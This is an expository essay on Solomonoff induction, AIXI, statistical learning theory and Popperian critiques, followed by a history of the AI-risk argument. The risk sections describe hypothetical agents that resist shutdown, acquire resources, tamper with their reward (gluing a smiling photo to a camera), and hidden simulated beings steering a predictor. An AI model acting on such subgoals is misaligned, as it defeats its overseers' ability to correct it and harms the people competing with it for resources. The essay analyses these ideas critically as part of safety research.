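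The notation *x*₍<*t*₎ stands for the bits before step *t*. The difference inside the brackets is the gap between the predictor's probability of a 1 and the true one, and 𝔼 is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. (Rathmanner and Hutter print a figure twice as large, because they add the errors for 0 to the errors for 1.)

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 35. That allows 35 predictions that are as wrong as possible, or 3,500 that are each wrong by 0.1. Because the total stays finite over an infinite sequence, the errors must shrink towards zero. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) stresses that the limit on the total depends only on the complexity of the source, not on the data.

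The proof works because the list includes the true source, *μ*, with a weight of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). The predictor therefore always assigns the data at least that fraction of the probability that the source assigns them. Bad forecasts lower this ratio on average, but it can never fall below 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so the predictor's total expected error is limited.

A limit on squared errors does not directly limit the number of wrong guesses, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* addresses this gap. A later version, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), compares Solomonoff's predictor with someone who knows the true probabilities and always bets on the more likely bit. If the source takes 100 bits to describe and this person would make a million mistakes on average, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 24,000 more on average. If the source is deterministic, the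 person makes no mistakes and the predictor makes fewer than 140.

These results are strong, but they can't be used to predict when the errors will occur. If a source changes its behaviour at the millionth step, specifying that step adds about 20 bits to the source's description and about 7 to the permitted total error. The forecast for that step may still be completely wrong. Hume's reader, who wants to know about the next loaf, learns only that the total number of serious errors is limited.

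The theorem's limit on total squared error also depends on the complexity of the source, which nobody can compute in general. If describing the source takes a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, the limit is about 2.8 billion. And the theorem assumes that a computer could calculate the source's probabilities. *The New AI* calls this assumption "apparently harmless", and Rathmanner and Hutter note that every physical system we know of seems to satisfy it. They may be right, but they learned this about the world from physics, so the theorem cannot be the foundation for learning about the world.

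### From prediction to action

Solomonoff's predictor watches a sequence without affecting it. In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that joins Solomonoff induction to the choice of actions that maximise expected reward. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. At step *k*, AIXI chooses the action

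$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for. Each program *q* is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the resulting observations and rewards.

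The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular course of events, given the agent's actions. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect from step *k* onwards. Each sum over *o* and *r* covers everything the environment might return at one step, and each "max" picks the best next action. These two operations alternate because the agent will know the earlier results when it makes its later choices. AIXI may therefore accept a poor reward now to find out what kind of environment it is in.

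Suppose that AIXI has one step left and that the programs of 10 and 14 bits are again the only ones that fit. The left door pays 0.05 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise. The right door pays 1 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise. The left door has an expected reward of 0.05 × 16/17, or about 0.047, and the right door has one of 1/17, or about 0.059. AIXI takes the right door even though it gives a probability of 16/17 to finding nothing there. It never has to decide which program is true. (Writers on AI risk later asked what such an agent would do to protect its reward.)

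Legg and Hutter turned this framework into a measure of intelligence. They collected more than 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and summed up what most of them share as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, *π*, is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. *E* is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Because of this limit, Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how much a reward today is worth compared with one next year. *V* is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is now the length of the shortest program for that environment. An agent's intelligence, Υ, is therefore its expected performance summed over all these environments, with simpler ones given more weight.

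One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a clever player notices when they are biased and changes the guess. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not adapt in this way. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue's programmers would have had to reprogram it.

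The measure favours breadth less than this example suggests. If one environment has a complexity of 10 bits and another has 14, the second has a sixteenth of the weight of the first. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other therefore scores higher than an all-rounder that earns 0.9 in both.

AIXI has the highest score of any agent, but only because the measure is what *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls a "dual" of the framework that defines AIXI. The score follows from these definitions, not from any test of AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents and looks for a practical substitute.

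### An ideal that nobody can run

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, for a reason that Alan Turing identified in 1936. To add up the weights, one must know which programs will print the data. Some programs will run for a very long time without printing the next bit, and there is no general method for telling whether they ever will. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of *M*(*x*) rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

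Supporters therefore use the method as a standard for judging practical methods. Leonid Levin devised a search procedure that gives more computing time to shorter programs, and *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* calls it an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that good approximations remain hard to find in any reasonably complex environment. A standard can be useful even if nobody meets it, as a frictionless plane is in physics, but physicists can calculate how much friction a real surface adds, while the gap between a real learner and Solomonoff's ideal is uncomputable.

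The weights also depend on the machine. On another universal machine the program that prints 1 next might take 16 bits and the one that prints 0 might take 12. The probability of a 1 would then be 1/17 instead of 16/17, on the same evidence. This revives Goodman's puzzle, because someone can design a machine for which "grue" is a basic instruction and "green" takes a longer program. An essay in the journal Glass Bead argues more broadly that scientists find simplicity useful within a particular theory, and that a formal rule of simplicity detached from any theory becomes arbitrary.

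Supporters answer with the theorem that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so the length of a hypothesis can differ between the two machines by at most the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that in the long run the predictor succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine. This guarantee is stronger than Reichenbach's because it also puts a finite limit on the total error. But a translator of 1,000 bits can add as much as 347 to that limit, and it can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A person with finite data therefore needs a sensible machine, and people judge which machines are sensible partly by what they already know about the world.

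Putnam's theorem of 1963 explains why uncomputability is hard to avoid. It uses a diagonal argument, which builds a counterexample to a rule by doing the opposite of what the rule predicts. Laplace's formula, (*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2), provides an example, with green emeralds as the successes. Whenever the formula gives green a probability above 1/2, the next emerald is blue, and otherwise it is green. The formula first gives 1/2, so the first emerald is green. It then gives 2/3, so the second is blue. It returns to 1/2, so the third is green, and then gives 3/5, so the fourth is blue. The colours alternate forever. This pattern is easy to see, but the formula favours green before every blue emerald and gives exactly 1/2 before every green one.

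A programmer can teach the learner about alternation, but the same trick works on the improved version. Given any computable predictor, a short program can run it on the sequence so far and print whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The resulting sequence follows a fixed rule, yet the predictor does badly at every step. The trick fails against Solomonoff's method only because no computer can run that method. Solomonoff's method includes this program among its hypotheses, and since the program is only a little longer than the predictor, the method would soon learn the sequence. If the predictor is a million bits long, the method's probabilities for the wrong bit would add up to only about 700,000 over the whole infinite sequence.

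Putnam's sequence is a curiosity for most scientific purposes, because nature is unlikely to produce the opposite of whatever a particular predictor forecasts. It matters more among competitors, because an opponent with a copy of someone's prediction program can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. Popperians can also draw on the theorem's result that no computable method of prediction is best for all problems, which means a finite learner must sometimes be ready to abandon its method.

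### Predicting without explaining

Even an ideal predictor might not understand anything. Its forecast is a weighted average of the predictions of many programs, and can combine a million that make incompatible assumptions about what exists. Someone who inspected it to learn why asthmatics survive pneumonia would find a list of weighted programs. Some might represent intensive care in some form, but none would be labelled as the explanation.

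Legg and Hutter would not regard this as a defect. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities lead to success. In their view, definitions that mention imagination or creativity only shift the problem, since someone must then define those terms. They also argue that a library holds a great deal of information without being intelligent, and that information is hardly knowledge unless someone can use it for a purpose. If understanding helps an agent succeed, it will raise the agent's score, and they see no reason to count it otherwise.

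This defends the measure well, but it doesn't explain as well how minds go beyond their data. In another example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?". The player keeps the note after answering "Yes" and loses it after answering "No". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be answering "Yes" each time, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. Legg and Hutter conclude that the intelligent choice can be the fatal one, since nothing in the first twelve rounds gives a warning. However, a person trying to explain the situation might have wondered by then why a stranger was giving away money. His guess might not save him, but it would give him a reason to leave that is not in the record of answers and payments.

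An inductivist can reply that this player draws on a lifetime of data about strangers, and that Solomonoff's method would too if it had the data. That seems right but incomplete. The mixture already contains every computable idea about strangers, so on this view having a new idea just means giving more weight to a program that was already there.

Rathmanner and Hutter take a similar view of new theories in science. A new hypothesis gets a weight based on its length, and the old evidence then counts as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start. A theory merely tailored to the data will be long and so will start with little weight. As an example, they contrast Copernicus's system of 1543 with the epicycles of the Greek astronomers. They credit him with giving up perfect spheres for something more elegant, but he kept circular motions and used epicycles of his own. Kepler replaced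 these with ellipses in 1609. In 1543 it was far from clear that a program for Copernicus's tables would have been shorter than one for the Greek system. His system was attractive partly because it explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and this affects a count of bits only to the extent that it shortens the program.

### No learner without assumptions

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved a family of "no-free-lunch" theorems showing that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Carnap's four swans illustrate this. Whatever the colours of the first three, there is one arrangement in which the fourth is white and one in which it isn't. So any rule for predicting the fourth swan from the first three is right in exactly eight of the sixteen arrangements, whether it predicts the same as most of the others, predicts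 the opposite or guesses from the weather.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the theorems average over worlds that nobody should take seriously, because most possible arrangements of a large world are random noise, while the actual world is full of structure. They point to programs that compress photographs of natural scenery by finding repeated patterns. Most scientists would agree, but the reply is itself an inference from the structure people have seen so far to the structure they expect to find. Solomonoff's method therefore still rests on an assumption, though the reply shows that the assumption is very weak for a method that achieves so much.

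The notebook page *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* concludes that blank slates do not learn. Something has to restrict in advance the hypotheses that a machine, a baby or a scientist considers, and for babies the obvious candidate is natural selection. Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), in *Machine Learning from Examples*, found the same need in a simple robot that adjusts its own behaviour as it moves towards a goal. Each version of the robot could learn only in the kind of place its designers had in mind, although they said that it assumed no knowledge of the world. When stuck among obstacles, one version learned to keep further away from them, which works when they are clustered, and another learned to squeeze between them, which works when they are evenly scattered.

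The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how much a learner must restrict itself. They measured a class of rules by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can sort in every possible way. Consider rules of the form "admit every patient above a certain age". The VC dimension of this class is 1, because the cut-off can be set to admit any one patient or send her home, but with two patients of different ages, no cut-off admits the younger and sends home the older. Rules that admit everyone between two ages have a VC dimension of 2. They can sort any two patients of different ages in all four ways, but they can't admit the youngest and oldest of three while sending home the one in the middle.

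In a book of 1995, Vapnik compared this idea with Popper's falsifiability. If a class of rules can fit every possible set of outcomes, then finding a rule in it that fits the actual outcomes means nothing, just as Adler's success with the child he had never seen meant nothing. A class with a small VC dimension rules out most sets of outcomes in advance, so a good fit is impressive. Vapnik could put a number on this. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

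$$\text{error on new cases}\le\text{error on old cases}+\sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of old cases and *h* is the VC dimension. With 10,000 patients and *δ* = 0.05, the age cut-off has an error rate on new patients at most 4 percentage points above its rate on the old ones. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the formula allows a gap of 63 points, which is no guarantee at all for a yes-or-no question.

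Popper judged the simplicity of a curve mainly by how few adjustable numbers it has, since a curve with fewer takes fewer observations to refute. Ranking curves by VC dimension often gives the same order, but not always. A family of sine waves whose only adjustable number is the frequency has an infinite VC dimension, because it can sort arbitrarily many suitably chosen points in every possible way. The VC dimension seems closer to what Popper wanted, because it depends on how much a class of theories forbids.

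The larger difference is that Vapnik made a promise about new cases, which Popper said no record of past tests could justify. He could do so because he assumed, much as Laplace did with his urn, that the old and new cases are independent draws from one unchanging population. That assumption would have failed for the pneumonia forecasts as soon as a hospital acted on them.

### Gillies, Miller and the decision tree

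Donald Gillies, who had defended the Popper–Miller proof in the 1980s, came to think that computers had shown Popper was wrong about induction. He argued this in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996), where he contrasted Popper with Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who had hoped in 1620 to turn discovery into a methodical procedure. According to Datteri and colleagues, Gillies relied mainly on programs like Ross Quinlan's ID3, which learns to classify things from examples.

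Given a table of pneumonia patients, ID3 finds the column that best separates those who survived from those who died. It divides the patients by that column and repeats the procedure within each group until every group contains only survivors or only patients who died. The resulting tree of questions is a rule for predicting whether a new patient will survive. ID3 stops at the first tree that accounts for the data, so it tends to produce short trees. Gillies concluded that machines perform induction, because a mechanical procedure had produced the rule from instances without anyone conjecturing it, and such rules often work on new cases.

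Miller responded in *Machine Guessing*, which he presented at a conference in Moscow on John Stuart Mill's logic and artificial intelligence. He distinguished inferences, which follow rules, from guesses, which do not. A machine like ID3 follows rules, but Miller considered the choice of those rules itself a guess. He quoted the Victorian philosopher William Whewell, who held that scientific discovery always depends on "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin". Miller argued that experience can eliminate such thoughts but cannot suggest them.

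Datteri and colleagues support this answer with technical detail. ID3 often overfits, meaning it picks up coincidences in its examples that do not hold elsewhere. They cite a study of five learning tasks with noisy data, in which overfitting reduced the accuracy of the decision trees by 10 to 25 per cent on most problems. A common remedy is to set aside some of the examples and remove any branch that does not improve accuracy on them, but this assumes that the reserved examples are more representative than the others. Trusting ID3 because it has worked before leads back to Hume's circle, since it uses induction to justify induction.

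They also redescribe ID3 as a deductive system. If one writes down its built-in preferences as a set of assumptions *B*, its prediction for a new patient follows logically from *B*, the examples and the patient's details. If the prediction is wrong, at least one of these premises must be false, as in any Popperian refutation. This redescription is correct, but it proves less than it may seem to, because one can turn any prediction rule, including Solomonoff's, into deduction by adding the rule to the premises. An engineer deciding whether to rely on the rule must then ask whether to rely on *B*.

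Gillies and his critics disagree less than they suppose. Miller and Datteri et al. are right that Quinlan's program ID3 doesn't justify its own rules, but Gillies can grant this and still point out that the program produced a general rule nobody had thought of. Popper's 1934 claim that the invention of a theory is not open to logical analysis now looks false for the kind of rules ID3 finds, because every step in finding them is explicit in the program.

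But ID3 can only combine the columns it is given. Datteri and colleagues note that it can't learn a concept such as "ancestor", which depends on a relation between things. Given the 1997 hospital records, with a column for asthma and none for intensive care, it could easily have repeated the mistake of predicting that asthmatics were safe. To correct the mistake, someone would first have had to suspect that the treatment mattered and add a column for it.

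## How the predictive model shaped the case for AI risk, 2001 to 2022

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is about machines that act on their predictions, as AIXI does, and not about systems that only make them, such as a decision tree that sorts pneumonia patients. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, published an early version of the argument in 2001 in a proposal for what he called Friendly AI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*.

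The argument has four premises. Intelligence is skill at predicting events and choosing means. That skill can serve almost any goal. Almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A machine that can improve its own intelligence may do so very quickly. If all four are true, people could build a machine with a carelessly chosen goal, lose the ability to correct it, and become obstacles to that goal.

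### Skill that can serve any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom takes intelligence to be "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure such skill in his 2008 essay *Optimization*. His measure counts the possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If they make up a fraction *f* of all possible outcomes, the agent's optimization power is −log₂ *f* bits. Someone who opens a safe at the first attempt, when only one of a million combinations works, has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. A reader objected that the best method by this measure is often to try every combination. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by calling intelligence *efficient* optimization, which means dividing optimization power by the resources used.

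Another reader worried that any behaviour could count as the pursuit of some preference. A stone rolling downhill, for instance, would count as skilled at reaching the bottom. Popper found the same fault in Adler's psychology. Yudkowsky answered that a claim about a system's preferences is useful only if it yields predictions in advance, which would have satisfied Popper. For example, someone playing Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

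Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. He finds support in Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could learn every moral truth and remain indifferent. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if moral knowledge does motivate, because a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides it, or might be excellent at finding means without ever grasping the moral facts. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very competent at pursuing his goals, for instance by scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays.

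The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist. John Danaher notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom's defence of it relies on stable, overwhelming final goals, and that Bostrom claims only that someone could program a machine to have them. Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, but this is a guess about engineering that the thesis doesn't support.

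### Subgoals and self-improvement

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed four "drives" that he expected in self-improving machines: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dropped the word because it suggests an urge. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which most people have a good reason to do but few have a drive to do.

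A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it placed no value on its own existence. A 10 per cent chance of shutdown before it starts would reduce the expected number of digits by a tenth. A change to its goal could reduce the number just as much. Faster algorithms and more computers would let it calculate more digits, and no number of digits would be enough. Even a modest goal might not limit a machine's use of resources. Bostrom imagines one that must make 32 paperclips and keeps using spare resources to check that it has made 32.

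Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. The paperclip machine keeps checking only if it doesn't have to give up anything it values to do so. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its final goal to win the trust of potential partners, and that gathering resources may not be worthwhile when technology is poor or rivals already own everything. A machine in a world full of stronger agents might therefore do best by cooperating, but Bostrom worries that it would stop as soon as cooperation was no longer the best way to achieve its goal.

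The premise about rapid self-improvement dates back to 1965, when I. J. Good, the statistician who later replied to Popper and Miller, proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarise the next step, in which the improved machines would find further ways to improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated it as open.

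### What AIXI adds

The separation of intelligence from goals is easy to see in AIXI because they occupy different parts of its formula. One part makes the forecasts, and another picks the action with the highest expected reward. The formula has no step for judging whether that reward is worth having. In the earlier example of two doors, AIXI took the right-hand one. If a programmer changes every "max" in the formula to "min", the agent makes exactly the same forecasts but takes the left-hand door.

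Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent with an arbitrary goal. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* replaces AIXI's reward with a utility function, which assigns a value to possible outcomes, and keeps the rest of the framework.

This shows that an agent with separate parts for prediction and goals is a coherent idea. But Hutter built that separation into AIXI, so the formula cannot show that every intelligent mind has it. AIXI also gives little support to the other two premises. It cannot undergo an intelligence explosion, because it already has the highest possible score. The premise about self-preservation also fits AIXI poorly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts AIXI with agents that are part of the world they reason about. AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself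 uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. It could learn to avoid an event that would end its rewards, but it could not understand that event as its own destruction.

### Interfering with the reward

A real machine's reward has to reach it by some physical route, which the machine might be able to control. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this experiment with a 2011 theoretical result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that an idealised agent designed to maximise reward would use a "delusion box" that let it raise the reward it observed.

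*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that advanced agents of this kind would do the same in the world at large. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives an example in which an agent receives a reward whenever its camera detects a smiling human. The agent can explain its past rewards as depending either on people smiling or on what the camera registers. All the data so far fit both hypotheses, just as the emeralds fitted both "green" and "grue". But this agent can test them by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

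Suppose people normally smile enough to earn the agent 0.8 per step, and the photograph will earn it 1 per step if the reward depends on the camera and nothing otherwise. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and has 1,000 steps left. If it tries the photograph for one step, it loses 0.8 if the hypothesis is false and gains 0.2 on every step if it is true. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2, and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, so the test is worthwhile. With only ten steps left, the expected gain would be 0.02, and the agent would not try the photograph. This is why Cohen and his co-authors discuss short planning horizons as a possible safeguard.

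The test would favour the camera hypothesis, because it is true. From then on, the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from removing the photograph, and it could always use more energy to protect the camera from ever more remote dangers. The researchers conclude that it would eventually compete with people for the energy they need to grow food. Their argument rests on six assumptions, which Michael Cohen lists in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

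1. The agent is at least as good as people at generating hypotheses about its unknown environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the physical signal.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible and cheap.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
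6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen describes how some of these might fail. An agent that has seen only chessboards would probably think that rewards come from winning at chess, because that is much simpler to specify than rewards that come from a computer in the wider world with a memory cell that records who won. His estimates, deliberately biased towards optimism, give humanity at most a 61 per cent chance of surviving if people develop human-level AI by 2070. He reached that figure by adding up personal guesses about laws, governments and careless developers, so it is much less convincing than the argument about the camera.

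The most serious objection is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that aims at reward. Cohen's critics point out that people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine. He replies that people also have innate desires, and that an agent which must master one new video game after another has to work out what causes reward and then pursue it. This reply shows that such an agent can learn what causes its reward, but not that reward is its final goal, since people can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. The objection fails for AIXI, because reward is its goal by definition. The dispute is therefore about which real machines resemble AIXI, and it continued after 2022. Steven Byrnes took up the same problem in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to a plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton for powerful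 agents that learn from experience.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had already looked for a remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One approach is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. Cohen objects that such an agent could still falsify the observations that go into the function, and that the proposed fix requires people to give the agent a perfect model of the world.

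The agent in Cohen's argument reasons much as Popper would advise. It thinks of two accounts of its reward, finds an experiment that separates them and accepts the result, so it does not make a bad induction. The first of the argument's six assumptions requires the agent to be good at coming up with ideas. Solomonoff's predictor has every computable hypothesis from the start, but a real machine would have to think of the hypothesis about the camera.

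### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, argued that even a predictor with no goals could be dangerous. Solomonoff's method considers all programs, including some short ones that simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes. Christiano argued that such beings could influence the method's predictions, an argument Mark Xu develops in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

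Suppose the straightforward program for predicting the data from someone's camera takes 1,000 bits. It has to specify the laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe. Another program takes 990 bits. It runs a universe with simple laws and prints whatever symbols appear in some easily specified place there. The beings in that universe work out that people elsewhere may be using Solomonoff's method to make decisions. They pick someone worth influencing, simulate that person's world and write the correct data in that place. The program does not need to specify the camera's location, because the beings have found it. It fits everything observed so far and is ten bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight of the straightforward program. When an important decision comes, the beings write whatever serves their purposes.

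Solomonoff's theorem does not rule this out. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit on total squared error allows about 347 completely wrong predictions. The predictor would drop the beings' program after its first false prediction, but one false prediction might be all the beings need. Bostrom had written in a 2012 footnote that a superintelligent agent might take seriously a related possibility, that another superintelligence was generating all its observations.

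The argument depends on several doubtful steps. Nobody knows whether universes with intelligent life have such short programs, or whether their inhabitants would care about users of Solomonoff's method. Nobody can run that method, and the beings could not calculate its predictions exactly either. A practical predictor could also give less weight to slow programs, including any that simulate a universe. Still, if Christiano is right, the standard ideal of prediction is unsafe to rely on, which matters for later plans to build predictors without goals, such as Yoshua Bengio's. His argument also gives Hume's problem a new form, in which someone has a motive to make the past a bad guide to the future.

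### Benthall's Bayesian model

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reached a reassuring conclusion from the same view of intelligence. He starts from Bostrom's account of self-improvement, in which intelligence, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, *O*, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, *R*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O(I)}{R(I)}$$

Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and effort is always a tenth of current intelligence. If resistance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 after 100 units of time. If resistance rises from 1 in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant 0.1 per unit of time and reaches only 11 in the same time. Benthall thinks resistance could plausibly rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first.

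Benthall then considers prediction, which he regards as part of intelligence in any domain. A Bayesian predictor can improve in four ways. It can calculate Bayes' rule more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can have a better prior, but he argues that it cannot choose one intelligently, since the prior is by definition whatever the predictor did not learn from data. Finally, it can get better data, but only by interacting with the world. He concludes that a machine could not bring about an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code, and that policymakers should worry more about access to data and hardware.

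In the LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper*, readers replied that a limit on improvement offers little comfort if it lies far above human ability. Evolution produced the mathematician John von Neumann with a brain that used about as much power as a light bulb. One reader added that the resistance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence. That seems right, because if resistance rises only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence in the example above reaches 36 and its growth is still accelerating. The same reader noted that a machine with internet access would already have more data than it could process. Benthall calls his case "not a decisive argument".

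A Popperian would object to Benthall's treatment of the prior. Einstein needed a new theory to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit, not new observations of the planet or a more exact use of Bayes' rule. In Benthall's model, a new theory is a change to the prior, the one factor he says no agent can improve intelligently. So the model leaves out the kind of progress Popper thought most important, and a machine capable of such progress might escape Benthall's limits. Benthall's argument still shows that the predictive model is compatible with calm as well as alarm about AI risk, depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

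### Whether the argument needs induction

Yudkowsky never tied the argument closely to any theory of learning. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for what he had in mind. In *Optimization* he called the notion of such a process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or help humanity on a global scale. The harm such a process could do does not depend on whether philosophers would call it intelligent.

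One of his examples is natural selection, which makes no inferences from data. Organisms vary by chance, and those that fail leave fewer descendants. Popper compared the growth of knowledge to this process, with conjectures in place of variations and criticism in place of death. Trial and the elimination of error can therefore hit very small targets without induction.

But natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot save resources for a use that has not yet arisen or guard against a threat that no organism has met. Bostrom's subgoals require an agent that can work out the consequences of its possible actions. Explanations are at least as useful for this as extrapolations, since they can cover cases that are missing from the records, as with the asthmatics. A machine that understood its situation could likewise anticipate the first attempt to shut it down. A mind that worked exactly as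 Popper described, but with a fixed goal, would have all the reasons Bostrom lists to pursue these subgoals. A Popperian can still doubt that more data and computing power will produce such a mind, but that doubt is about when the danger might arise.

The argument therefore requires foresight and a fixed goal, and the fixed goal is harder to reconcile with Popper's view of the mind. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that pursuing a goal with settled concepts is very different from pursuing it while the concepts themselves change. Yudkowsky replied that people who light their homes with geothermal energy have the same goal as candle-makers did, but use means that the candle-makers could not have imagined. His reply works for light, which people can recognise however they produce it, but less well for a machine built in 1750 to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed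 burning things released. Once the machine discovered that phlogiston did not exist, it would have to decide what its goal had meant. AIXI never faces this problem, because its goal is to maximise a number, but a mind that kept inventing new explanations might face it often. Such a mind could settle on an interpretation that its makers would hate, so the problem does not guarantee safety. Deutsch goes further and denies that a creative mind would keep a fixed goal at all.

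## Deutsch's account of intelligence as creating explanations, 1997 to 2012

Deutsch's doubt about fixed goals comes from a theory of knowledge he set out in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In 2012 he applied it to AI in the essay "Creative Blocks". He agrees with Popper that knowledge begins with guesses and grows as people find and remove errors, but he thinks Popper paid too little attention to what the guesses are for. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, Deutsch says that discovering good explanations "is what the whole thing is about". On this view, testability matters only because scientists in fields such as physics can use tests to criticise explanations.

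### The oracle and the spaceship

Some scientists regard a theory as only a tool for making predictions. Deutsch quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that it "simply doesn't matter" whether astronomers ascribe the images on their photographic plates to gravitational fields or to curved space-time, as long as they can predict the images correctly. Deutsch responds by imagining that a visitor from another planet leaves behind an oracle, a machine that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship to it and learn that the ship would explode on take-off, but they would have to design the ship and work out why it would explode themselves. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace laboratories, but scientists would still need theories.

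The oracle would be more useful than Deutsch allows. If the ship had a thousand parts, the engineers could ask about strengthening each one in turn, and after a thousand questions they would know whether strengthening any one part prevented the explosion. They could also ask about random changes to the design and keep the ones that made the ship fly further. AIXI works roughly this way, combining forecasts with a search through possible actions. But such a search becomes hopeless when many things have to be right at once. If a design involves a hundred yes-or-no choices and only one combination flies at all, the engineers can expect to ask about 600 billion billion billion questions, nearly all of which someone who understands rockets could skip.

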